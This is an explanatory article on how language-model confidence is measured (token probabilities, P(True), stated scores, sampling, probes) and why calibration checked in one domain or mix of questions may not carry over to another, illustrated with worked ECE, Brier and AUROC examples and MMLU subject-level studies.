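# Task-specific confidence and the danger of transferring trust across domains

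## What a model's confidence is and how its accuracy is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will answer questions on almost any subject. For each answer, a researcher can also obtain the model's confidence, a number from 0 to 1 that represents the probability that the answer is right. Confidence may match the model's accuracy on one kind of question, such as school arithmetic, but be far from it on another, such as drug doses. Users face a similar difficulty when they have seen a model succeed at one task and must decide how strong that success is as evidence about the next.

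In 2023, a young lawyer named Crabill used ChatGPT for a motion to set aside a summary judgment after it had accurately answered his simple questions, according to Above the Law's *Lawyer figures out ChatGPT made up fake cases in his brief* (2023). The motion he filed cited cases that do not exist. In court documents he attributed his mistake to "the accuracy of prior validated responses" and to how accurate the citations looked. The responses he had checked were to other questions. Two years later, Matthew Reeves, a partner at the law firm Butler Snow, told a federal judge that he had first used such tools for "dietary matters" and then moved on to legal research, News From The States reported. The judge removed three of the firm's lawyers from the case, according to ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*.

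### Where the number comes from

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the tokens it picked. This product shrinks as the answer gets longer, so four tokens at 0.9 each give 0.66 and twenty give 0.12, even though the model was equally certain at every step. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) describe the usual correction in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*: take the T-th root of the product for an answer of T tokens, which gives 0.9 in both cases. Token probabilities work well for multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is one letter. They are harder to use for free text, because the same answer can be worded in different ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues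 point out in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are all the same answer, so each wording gets only part of that answer's probability.

One way around this is to turn the answer into a true-or-false question. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. They called the probability the model assigned to "true" P(True). Without worked examples in the prompt, most values were close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Adding examples improved calibration, and showing the model several of its own alternative answers improved it further.

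The simplest method is to ask the model for a number. The prompt in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows the model a question and a proposed answer and requests a score from 0 to 100, which the researchers divide by 100. This works on any chatbot, including those that hide their token probabilities. But stated confidence is coarse. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which over 75% of responses on the 0-to-100 scale fell on just three values; a 0-to-20 scale did better. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

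A model's confidence can be estimated without asking it how confident it is, by sampling several answers to the same prompt and measuring how many agree. The answers can differ because models usually pick tokens partly at random. In an example from Yang, Wu and colleagues' *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), seven of ten samples agree, so the confidence is 0.7. To decide which samples agree, Nakkiran and colleagues used a second language model to reduce each reply to a short standard answer. They found that the share of samples that agree tracks accuracy well in base models, which have learned only to predict text, but no longer does after reinforcement learning. The method requires generating ten answers instead of one, and it can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

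A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations, rather than its written output, to predict whether its answer will be right. Activations are the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. Training a probe requires labelled answers and access to the model's internals. Running one takes less compute than generating a single token, according to Yang and colleagues.

These methods can disagree about the same questions. In Yang and colleagues' tests on trivia, P(True) was closer to the truth than stated confidence for one small model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, and further from it for another, Qwen3-8B. So a claim that a model is well calibrated is incomplete without the confidence signal used. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call for every evaluation to report it. They add that users and downstream software see only the text, so a good result for token probabilities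 may not help them.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated on a set of questions if a fraction *p* of the answers it gives with confidence *p* are right. Calibration is a property of the whole set, so a single answer given with 80% confidence can't show that 80% was wrong, whether the answer is right or not. Discrimination is the degree to which the model gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever its overall level of confidence.

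Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

$$ECE = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|acc(b) - conf(b)\right|$$

Here *N* is the number of answers, *n_b* the number in bin *b*, *acc(b)* the share of them that are right and *conf(b)* their average confidence. The Brier score uses no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence *p_i* and the outcome *y_i*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

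$$Brier = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one right and one wrong answer at random, and wager that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the wager wins, with a tie counting as half a win:

$$AUROC = \Pr(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^+ = s^-)$$

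where *s⁺* is the confidence of the right answer and *s⁻* that of the wrong one. For ECE and Brier lower is better. For AUROC higher is better, and 0.5 is chance.

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right. It assigns a confidence of 0.9 to six answers, and five of those are right. It assigns 0.7 to the other four, and two of those are right.

Accuracy in the 0.9 bin is 5/6, or 0.833, a gap of 0.067. Accuracy in the 0.7 bin is 0.5, a gap of 0.2. ECE is the average of these gaps weighted by bin size, which is 0.6 × 0.067 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.12.

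For the Brier score, a right answer at 0.9 confidence adds 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.7, a right answer adds 0.09 and a wrong one adds 0.49. The total is 5 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 2 × 0.09 + 2 × 0.49 = 2.02, which divided by ten answers gives a score of 0.202.

AUROC compares each right answer with each wrong one, so seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 10 pairs, the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2, and the two tie in 9. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (10 + 4.5)/21, or 0.69.

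Now keep the same ten answers and change only the confidence.

| Confidence on the ten answers | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on six (five right), 0.7 on four (two right) | 0.12 | 0.202 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 on all ten | 0 | 0.210 | 0.5 |
| 1.00 on the seven right, 0.99 on the three wrong | 0.30 | 0.294 | 1 |

The model in the middle row gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone decide which three answers to check. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this a degenerate case and recommends reading the two measures together. The bottom row follows an example in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026). A cut-off between 0.99 and 1.00 would catch every error, but a person who reads "99%" on a wrong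 answer will be badly misled.

The Brier score is slightly better for the top row than for the perfectly calibrated one. This is because, as *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (2024) explains, the score combines miscalibration with how informative the confidence is. It splits into three parts, which for the top row are 0.019 for miscalibration, minus 0.027 for separating better answers from worse, plus 0.21 for accuracy times (1 − accuracy). Confidence has no effect on the last part, which is 0.21 for a model that is right 70% of the time and 0.09 for one that is right 90% of the time. A lower Brier score in a second domain may therefore mean only that the questions there were easier.

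The same answers can give a different ECE depending on how they are binned. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of answers in each, while *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses ten of equal width. The ten answers in the example are also far too few for a reliable ECE. If one more of the answers at 0.7 had been right, the ECE would have dropped from 0.12 to 0.06.

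Yang and colleagues distinguish two things that confidence can predict, the chance that one particular answer is right and the share of attempts at a question that a model gets right. If a model answers a question correctly on 60% of tries, a confidence of 0.6 exactly predicts its success rate. Scored against single answers, the same confidence has an average Brier score of 0.24, all of it due to the randomness of the model's sampling. Predicting the success rate is more useful for deciding whether to give the model a task at all, while predicting whether a single answer is right is more useful for deciding whether to use that answer.

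### What counts as a domain

Each of these figures applies to a particular set of questions. Nakkiran and colleagues write that the definition of calibration "depends crucially on the distribution", meaning the mix of questions and correct answers over which the average is taken. A domain is a set of questions or tasks that share subject matter, format or setting. Accuracy and confidence differ between subjects, but other differences, such as those in format or setting, can matter as much.

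A change in question format can mark a boundary between domains. Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in multiple-choice exam questions with "none of the above". The subjects stayed the same, but accuracy fell sharply and calibration on that option became much worse, because even their largest model chose it too rarely. Difficulty can also mark a boundary. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for its chance of success on two sets of factual questions and compared its replies with its actual success rate. Its Brier score was 0.25 on the easier set and 0.47 on the harder one, which is worse than the 0.31 that random numbers would have scored there. Language can be a boundary too, and *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) applies ECE, Brier score and AUROC to multilingual models. The population behind the questions can also matter. A model's record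 on pharmacists' questions about adult doses is weak evidence of how it will do on parents' questions about infant doses, though both would be classed as "drug dosing".

How broadly to define a domain is a judgement, and it determines what counts as evidence. In a domain that is too broad, overconfidence on some questions can cancel out underconfidence on others, producing a good average that describes neither group. A domain that is too narrow has too few checked answers to support an estimate. Producing a citation to a real case is a different task from answering a simple question, though Crabill's early and later questions might both have passed for "research". If he had separated the two tasks, he would have had no track record to rely on for citations.

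### Accuracy, self-knowledge and trust

A model's accuracy in a domain is separate from how well its confidence tracks that accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense compare two models that are each right 90% of the time. If one assigns low confidence to its errors and the other assigns them the same confidence as its correct answers, the first is much more useful. A model can also be poor at a task while its confidence matches its accuracy, as when it gets only 20% of a set of hard questions right and assigns about 20% confidence to its answers.

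The second claim is hard to test cleanly because AUROC partly reflects skill at the task itself. Servajean and Servajean borrow a correction from psychology called meta-d′, the level of skill an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the model's actual skill, d′, gives a ratio that equals 1 when the ratings reflect all the available information. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 all fell below 1 on three two-way classification tasks.

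Confidence can also look like self-knowledge when it mostly reflects how hard a question appears. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, tested this on versions of the same model saved at different points in its training. They kept only questions that one version got right and another got wrong, so that question difficulty could not explain the difference. For the model Marin 8B on Jeopardy questions, confidence based on agreement had an AUROC of 0.886 on the full set and 0.760 on the selected questions. Confidence still carried information about what each version had learned, but less than the full-set AUROC suggested.

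Trust is a person's belief that the system will be right, and reliance is acting on its output. Crabill did both, but a person can do one without the other. A lawyer might believe every citation and still check them because the court requires it, or have doubts and file anyway when the deadline comes. Asking people in an experiment how much they trust a system therefore measures something different from recording whether they follow its advice. How confident an answer sounds can affect both trust and reliance. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that people tend to act on a wrong answer that sounds confident and to double-check a right one that sounds hesitant. They also reviewed the public technical reports and model cards of nine model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of capability and safety scores but no calibration results.

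## Why calibration depends on the mix of questions

A claim that a model is calibrated covers only the source domain, *S*, where somebody checked the answers:

$$P_S(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

for every confidence *p* that the model gives. The target domain, *T*, is where people go on to use the model, and the equation doesn't mention it. A model calibrated in *S* stays calibrated in *T* only if its answers at each level of confidence are right equally often in both.

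To see what could change that share, sort the answers at confidence *p* into groups *g*, such as subjects:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid p) = \sum_g P(g \mid p)\,P(\text{correct} \mid g, p)$$

Accuracy at confidence *p* is the average of the question groups' accuracies at that confidence, weighted by each group's share of the answers there. If the shares and the group accuracies both stay fixed, calibration stays fixed too.

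### Two subjects in one average

Suppose a model answers 500 history questions and 500 questions about drug doses, and gives 80% confidence every time. It gets 475 of the history questions right (95%) and 325 of the dosing questions (65%). That makes 800 correct out of 1,000, or 80%, so the pooled calibration error is zero. But the model is 15 points underconfident on history and 15 points overconfident on dosing.

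A hospital now adopts the model, and 90% of the hospital's questions are about dosing. The model's accuracy when it states 80% confidence becomes 0.9 × 65% + 0.1 × 95% = 68%. The model and its accuracy on each subject haven't changed. Each ten-point increase in dosing's share of the questions lowers overall accuracy at that confidence level by three points.

In *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024) use the same percentages for two groups of questions and point out that a person who asks about only one group gets that group's error, not the average. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a model that is overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about state capitals but could still be perfectly calibrated overall.

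### When the mix of questions changes

The hospital is a case of covariate shift, in which the mix of questions changes but each question keeps the same chance of a right answer. A model stays calibrated under this kind of shift if it is calibrated within each group whose share changes. If the model had given 95% confidence on history questions and 65% on dosing questions, it would have been calibrated at any mix of the two. Accuracy at the hospital would still have been 68%, but average confidence would also have been 68%.

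*Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) also gives a weaker condition, which it credits to Kim and colleagues. Each source answer gets a weight, which is the share of its kind of question in the target divided by the share in the source. If the weighted errors average zero at every confidence level, the model will be calibrated in the target. In the example, dosing gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and history gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weighted average error is 0.5 × 1.8 × (−0.15) + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.15 = −0.12, which is the hospital's 12-point shortfall. Multicalibration, which requires calibration in many overlapping groups at once, protects against changes of mix that can be described in terms of those groups.

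### How often errors cancel in real models

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for cancelling errors in 48 dataset-model pairs, using twelve base models with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters and four benchmarks. Three of these benchmarks are multiple-choice exams, one of them medical. In the fourth, the model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. They measured confidence from the token probabilities of the answer letters.

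Splitting the questions by subject can miss such errors, because the regions where a model is overconfident need not follow subject lines. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore trained a small neural network to find the regions:

1. For each question they computed a residual, the outcome (1 or 0) minus the confidence. A wrong answer at 0.8 has a residual of −0.8 and a right one +0.2.
2. The network used the language model's internal activations to place each question at a point in a space. The residuals of nearby training questions, averaged, estimate the local error. A negative average means overconfidence.
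3. Training rewarded large local averages in either direction, which the network could achieve by separating questions with opposite errors. A penalty kept it from putting each question on its own, where the average would be a single noisy outcome.
4. On held-out questions, they measured calibration separately where the local average was below −0.05 and where it was above 0.05.

In 80% of the pairs, the worse of these two regions had a higher calibration error than the test set as a whole. In 18 pairs, the difference was at least 0.06, and the worse region held 41% of the test questions on average.

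A search for bad regions will find some by chance, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar repeated the search on six pairs with shuffled training labels. For Ministral-3-14B on the reply-preference task, the difference was 0.117 with the real labels and 0.000 with shuffled ones. For Qwen3-8B on the same task, it was 0.135 and 0.063, so the search itself could account for nearly half of the difference found with real labels. Some of the 48 pairs also showed fairly uniform overconfidence, so there were few opposing errors to cancel out. The study covers only base models and two-way outcomes, so it doesn't show how common the problem is in chatbots' free-text answers. It also gives no reason to expect larger models to avoid the problem, since the variation grew with size in several model families.

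Correcting a model's average confidence can increase how much accuracy varies among answers with the same confidence. In one test in *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024), standard recalibration improved the Brier score but raised the grouping loss, which reflects this variation, from 0.95 to 1.14.

### Inputs unlike any in the source

Reweighting works only for kinds of questions that the source contains. If the target has new kinds, the source has no data on how the model does on them.

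In the best-known demonstration of what can happen then, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues trained image classifiers on ordinary pictures and tested them on pictures with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. They compared a plain network with several methods meant to improve its confidence, including temperature scaling and an ensemble. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by a single number, fitted on held-out source data, before converting them to probabilities. The ensemble averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks. With every method, accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortion increased. The ECE figures below are for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, across all the distortions.

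| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Temperature scaling worked well under mild distortion but much less well under severe distortion. On a dataset of online advertisements in which the researchers randomly replaced some input values, it made calibration worse, with a median expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.113, compared with 0.097 without it. They concluded that better calibration on matched data does not usually mean better calibration on shifted data.

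These networks were tiny by current standards, and *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites later work in which larger models and more pretraining data tended to improve calibration under shift. The sizes of the 2019 errors are therefore a poor guide to the errors of today's language models. But a calibration check on source questions still provides no information about kinds of questions it didn't include.

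### When the rate of right answers changes

In label shift, where the "label" is whether an answer is right, the overall rate of right answers changes, but the distributions of confidence among right answers and among wrong answers stay the same. Suppose a calibrated model gets 80% of source questions right but only 50% of target questions. The odds of a right answer fall from 4:1 to 1:1, and by Bayes' rule they fall by the same factor of four at every level of confidence. On the target questions, answers given with 95% confidence are right 83% of the time, those with 90% confidence are right 69% of the time, and those with 80% confidence are right half the time.

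Suppose a model is calibrated on one mix of questions and then gets a harder mix, where fewer of its answers are right but its confidence is distributed as before among right answers and among wrong ones. It will no longer be calibrated, unless its confidence is always 0 or 1 and never mistaken. Its AUROC will stay the same, because AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of right and wrong answers. The model can therefore rank its answers as well as before while every percentage it gives is too high.

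Even an ideal predictor becomes miscalibrated when the mix of classes changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, started with two equally common classes and a predictor that gave the exact probability of each class for every case. They then made one class four times as common as the other. By their formula, a case that had a 50% chance of belonging to that class now has an 80% chance, but the old predictor still gives 50%.

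If the change is label shift, correcting for it requires no labelled target answers. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) shows how to estimate the share *a* of right answers in the target. For example, if 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones in the source have confidence above 0.7, and 65% of all answers in the target do, then 0.9*a* + 0.4(1 − *a*) = 0.65, so *a* is 50%. The method fails if right and wrong answers get high confidence equally often.

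Podkopaev and Ramdas consider label shift a reasonable assumption where diseases cause symptoms, because in a pandemic more people are ill but the illness causes the same symptoms. The assumption is harder to defend for a language model. Its success rate may fall because the questions have become harder, and harder questions can also change its confidence.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) varied difficulty while keeping the task the same. The researchers gave eleven models a person's sex and current age and asked them to predict the person's age at death. The models also estimated the probability that their prediction would be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers compared these estimates with US life tables. At the one-year margin, average confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. On easier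 versions, the models tended to be underconfident. People show the same hard-easy effect, and the simplest explanation is that difficulty affects accuracy more than confidence.

The models, all released in 2024 or 2025, differed widely in how much their overconfidence grew with difficulty. For each added point of difficulty, Claude Haiku 3's overconfidence rose by 0.996 points, which means its confidence hardly changed. DeepSeek-R1's overconfidence rose by 0.053 points. So a drop in the success rate need not ruin calibration if the model's confidence drops with it.

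### When the same question has a different right answer

Suppose a regulator lowers the recommended dose of several drugs. The questions, the model's answers and its confidence stay the same, but some answers that were right are now wrong. If 50 of the 325 correct dosing answers in the example become wrong, accuracy on those 500 questions falls from 65% to 55%. A change in the relation between a question and correctness is called concept shift. Calibration is unchanged if the newly right and newly wrong answers happen to balance at each confidence level, or if the model's confidence depends only on features whose relation to correctness has not changed.

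In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) looked for a way to detect whether a model relies on features whose meaning changes from one setting to another, which they call spurious. In their example, a classifier gives some patients in two hospitals a 0.9 probability of illness, but 85% of those patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in the other. The classifier may be relying on a spurious feature, such as the marks that technicians put on X-rays. If 90% of those patients are ill in every hospital, the classifier is more likely to be using features that will also work in a new one.

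Calibration in each of several domains is enough to guarantee calibration in any mixture of them. For domains outside the mixture, Wald and colleagues proved a stronger result in a simplified setting. If a classifier is calibrated in enough training domains, it gives no weight to spurious features, and is therefore calibrated in every new domain of the same family. Each training domain puts a constraint on the weights of the spurious features, and with enough different constraints only zero satisfies them all. The main proof for classifiers makes these assumptions:

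- The classifier is linear, meaning that it adds up weighted features, and the features follow normal distributions within each class.
- There are more than twice as many training domains as spurious features, so ten such features require at least 21 domains.
- The domains differ enough from one another that no special relation holds among them.
- There are no hidden variables, and the domain has no direct effect on the label.
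- Each domain's distribution is known exactly, with no sampling error.

The change in dosing rules violates the condition that the domain has no direct effect on the label. The same question can have a different right answer in a country with its own guidelines, and calibration in 21 other countries does not protect against that.

Wald and colleagues also trained neural networks with a penalty for miscalibration in any training domain. Accuracy rose from 66.7% to 75.8% at detecting tumours in tissue images from an unseen hospital, and from 32.6% to 44.2% on satellite images in the worst unseen region. The accuracy gains support the idea that calibration across domains discourages reliance on spurious features, but they don't show that confidence was calibrated in the unseen hospital or regions. Wald and colleagues regard the theory more as motivation for the method than as a full justification.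 For a language model, separate calibration results from many domains are better evidence than one pooled figure that it will be calibrated in a new domain, but they don't guarantee it.

### Why labels or assumptions are necessary

A hospital may have thousands of its own questions on file but no checked answers. Two hospitals could have the same questions and get the same answers from the model, with the same confidence. Because their dosing rules differ, answers given with 80% confidence could be right 80% of the time at one hospital and 40% at the other. Any method that works without checked answers receives the same input from both hospitals, so it must return the same accuracy estimate, which will be wrong for at least one of them.

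In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved more generally that labelled source data and unlabelled target data determine a model's accuracy in the target domain only if assumptions about the shift leave just one possible relation between inputs and correct labels. They also showed that knowing the shift is either covariate shift or label shift, without knowing which, isn't enough.

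Suppose a calibrated model gives half its answers in the source domain 0.9 confidence and the other half 0.5, so it is right 70% of the time. In the target domain, only 30% of its answers have 0.9 confidence. Either kind of shift could cause this drop from 50% to 30%.

| In the target | If the mix of questions changed | If the rate of right answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at 0.9 confidence | 90% | 60% |
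| Accuracy at 0.5 confidence | 50% | 14% |
| Overall accuracy | 62% | 28% |

Under covariate shift, the model is still calibrated, and its confidence is lower because the questions are harder. Under label shift, it is badly overconfident. Collecting more unlabelled questions won't show which shift has occurred. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that they give a more precise estimate of the mix but no information about how the labels arise. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that work on calibration without target labels usually assumes something about the shift.

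Such assumptions can be good enough in practice. Garg and colleagues' method sets a confidence cut-off so that the share of source answers above it equals the source accuracy. It then estimates target accuracy as the share of target answers above the same cut-off. In their tests, mostly on images, it was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods, though their theorem implies that it must fail on some shifts. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tests a calibration method on mathematics questions in languages other than those it was fitted on. The method's formal guarantee doesn't hold when the language changes, but its ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities.

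The failures can be severe. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) describes a probe that signals when a video model has enough evidence to answer. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.10 and 0.14 in its own domain and 0.81 on an outside benchmark. A repair that used labelled examples from the target domain helped when the base rate had changed, but made accuracy slightly worse when it hadn't. Someone deploying the probe may not know whether the base rate has changed.

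Checking answers from the target domain can distinguish the two cases. In the example with 0.9 and 0.5 confidence, a random sample of twenty answers at 0.9 should contain about 18 correct ones if only the mix of questions changed, and about 12 if the rate of correct answers at that confidence changed.

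## How well confidence works in different subjects

Most of the evidence on how well confidence works in different subjects comes from giving a model exam questions, asking how sure it is of each answer, and comparing its stated confidence with the answer key. The results depend on the subject, but also on how the researcher asks and how many mistakes the model makes.

### What held and what weakened in 2022

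Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, gave multiple-choice questions to base models of up to 52 billion parameters and took the probability a model assigned to each answer letter as its confidence in that answer. The largest model was well calibrated on BIG-Bench, a broad collection of tasks, and on logic problems, reading comprehension and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Across the BIG-Bench tasks, they found no clear link between how often the model was right on a task and how well calibrated it was.

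For its confidence to be reliable, the model had to see all the options, each labeled with a letter, before choosing. A version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback looked badly calibrated, but temperature scaling with the same temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests.

Kadavath and colleagues then trained the model to predict, before answering, whether it would get a question right. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". To make the training data, they had the model answer each trivia question 30 times and recorded the share of right answers. They trained one version on trivia alone and another on the first four tasks in the table. Neither version's training included the school mathematics problems.

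| Task | Trivia training: AUROC | Trivia training: Brier | Four-task training: AUROC | Four-task training: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

Discrimination carried over from trivia better than calibration did. On arithmetic, the trivia-trained version separated the questions it could answer from those it couldn't even better than it did on trivia, but its Brier score was more than four times that of the version with arithmetic training. On story completion, it predicted failure on almost every question, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 from answering "50%" every time.

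Broader training helped on school mathematics, but the model's predictions, which had mostly been too low, became too high. Someone who knew only the model's record on the training tasks could not have predicted whether its confidence would be too high or too low on the new task.

### Thirty-three models on one exam

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) is a much larger comparison, covering 33 models from eight families, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The questions come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects. Cacioli sorted 56 of the subjects into six groups and drew 250 questions from each. The models answered each question with a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and were not told to reason first. The main measure was AUROC, so the results concern discrimination, not calibration.

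| Subject group | Mean AUROC, 33 models | Gemini 2.5 Pro: AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 95% interval | Gemini 2.5 Pro: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 0.889 | 0.794–0.960 | 17 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 | 0.619 | 0.484–0.788 | 11 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 | 0.754 | 0.623–0.893 | 15 |
| Humanities | 0.688 | 0.623 | 0.449–0.844 | 6 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 0.485 | 0.469–0.497 | 7 |
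| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 0.573 | 0.478–0.777 | 6 |

On average, a right answer in an applied subject such as law or accounting gets higher confidence than a wrong one 75% of the time, compared with about 66% in formal reasoning and natural science. When Cacioli resampled the questions at random 500 times, applied subjects ranked first every time, and formal reasoning and natural science each ranked in the bottom two more than 90% of the time. The middle of the ranking is much less certain. After a correction for 15 comparisons, applied subjects were reliably ahead of every group except factual recall, and no other pair of groups differed reliably.

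Difficulty doesn't explain the order in any simple way. The models were least accurate on the applied questions (82.8%) and most accurate on the humanities (92.2%). Cacioli suggests that a model may have a clearer internal sign of whether it has retrieved a fact, while in a formal argument it can reach a wrong answer through steps that all look plausible. The study doesn't test this explanation.

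Gemini 2.5 Pro had the widest spread across subjects of any model. Its confidence was excellent at picking out errors in applied subjects but useless in natural science, a difference that its overall AUROC of 0.712 does not show. A lawyer who had learned to double-check only its low-confidence answers would have had a good system for law, but on these figures the same system would not have worked for chemistry.

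### When a model makes too few mistakes to judge

Gemini 2.5 Pro's AUROC of 0.485 in science is based on 171 answers, of which seven were wrong. The published numbers are consistent with the model giving the same high confidence to all seven wrong answers and to all but about five of the 164 right ones. One more wrong answer, given with low confidence, would have raised the AUROC to about 0.55.

That value is well outside the published interval of 0.469 to 0.497. The interval comes from resampling the same answers, and if all seven errors had the same confidence, no resample can include an error with a different one. The science interval is too narrow to support Cacioli's argument that, because the two intervals don't overlap, the gap between applied subjects and science is not sampling noise. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also the most extreme of the 33 models, and its run stopped after 981 of the 1,500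 questions. The result is a good reason to test the model's confidence in science, but it doesn't establish that this confidence is worthless.

Other strong models have the same problem because they make few errors. Claude Opus 4.6 tied for the highest accuracy in the study, at 95.1%. It made eight errors on the 250 humanities questions, so the interval for its AUROC there runs from 0.421 (below chance) to 0.940 (nearly perfect). At 95% accuracy, collecting 50 errors in one subject takes about 1,000 questions. Harder questions would produce errors faster, but they may not resemble the questions that users ask.

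The figures can change considerably when a test is repeated. The model GLM-5 answered the same 598 questions twice, three months apart, and 98.5% of its answers were either right both times or wrong both times. But its AUROC in formal reasoning rose from 0.609, based on three errors, to 0.757, based on five.

Cacioli also split the questions into random halves and compared each model's pattern of strong and weak subjects in one half with its pattern in the other. The median correlation was only 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Overall AUROC was much more consistent between halves, with a correlation of 0.87 across models. So the study gives a fairly reliable ranking of models by how informative their confidence is on MMLU as a whole, but it can't identify the subjects in which a particular model is weak.

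The six subject groups are also a weak guide to where a model's confidence is informative. Cacioli found that models with informative confidence in one subject were no more likely to have it in other subjects from the same group than in subjects from other groups. The average correlation between two subjects was 0.173 whether they shared a group, like physics and chemistry, or not, like physics and history. Individual applied subjects were not reliably ahead of individual science and formal subjects either. A hospital therefore can't learn much about a model's confidence in medicine from an average for "applied and professional" questions.

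Errors in extracting confidence scores from replies can also distort the results. The first version of the study reported near-chance discrimination for GPT-oss-120B, with an AUROC of 0.530. However, the software had failed to find a confidence score in 980 of the model's 1,500 replies and had entered 50 instead. On the 518 usable replies, the AUROC was 0.800.

### The effect of how the question is asked

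Twenty of the 33 models had also taken a yes/no confidence test from Cacioli's *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), in which they decided after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. The rank correlation between their scores on this test and their scores for numerical confidence on MMLU was 0.00. If models had a stable ability to recognise their own mistakes, those that did well on one test should also have done well on the other.

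Cacioli found that models' results on a yes/no confidence test did not always match how well their stated confidence worked on MMLU. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers, which makes its yes/no confidence nearly useless, but its stated confidence on MMLU had an AUROC of 0.769. Three Gemma 3 models passed a validity check on the yes/no test, but their stated confidence on MMLU had AUROCs between 0.498 and 0.565.

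The format may not fully explain the result, because the two tests also used different questions. DeepSeek-R1 made only six errors on the yes/no test, so there is little evidence on whether it withdrew the answers it should have. With only 20 models, a true correlation of 0.4 could easily produce an observed value near zero. The result still rules out using a yes/no test as a substitute for stated confidence on another exam.

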